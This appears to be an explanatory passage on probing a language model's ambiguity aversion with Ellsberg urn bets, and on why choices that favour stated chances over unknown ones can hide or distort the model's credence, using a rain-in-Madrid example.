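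But a model could choose the known urn almost every time even if it only slightly dislikes unknown chances. If its credence in drawing red from the unknown urn is 0.5, the two options are equally good, so even a slight preference for a stated chance could decide every choice. Researchers could measure the strength of this preference by reducing the number of red balls in the known urn. A model with only a slight preference would switch to the unknown urn when the known urn had 24 red balls instead of 25. A model that still chose the known urn when it had only 5 red balls would probably be reacting to the presence of a number.

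The model might also have a lower credence in drawing red from the unknown urn than from the known one. All the bets were on red, so the results can't rule this out. The version of Ellsberg's experiment in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) includes bets on both colours. A model with this lower credence should prefer the unknown urn when betting on black. If a model prefers the known urn for both colours, no single credence explains its choices.

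The same check works for rain in Madrid. Suppose the model's credence in rain is 0.4, but its choices favor stated chances over unknown ones, so it treats a bet on rain as equivalent to a stated 25% chance and a bet on no rain as equivalent to a stated 45% chance. These add up to only 70%. Scaling them up to total 100% wouldn't recover the model's credence, because it would give about 0.36 for rain instead of 0.4.
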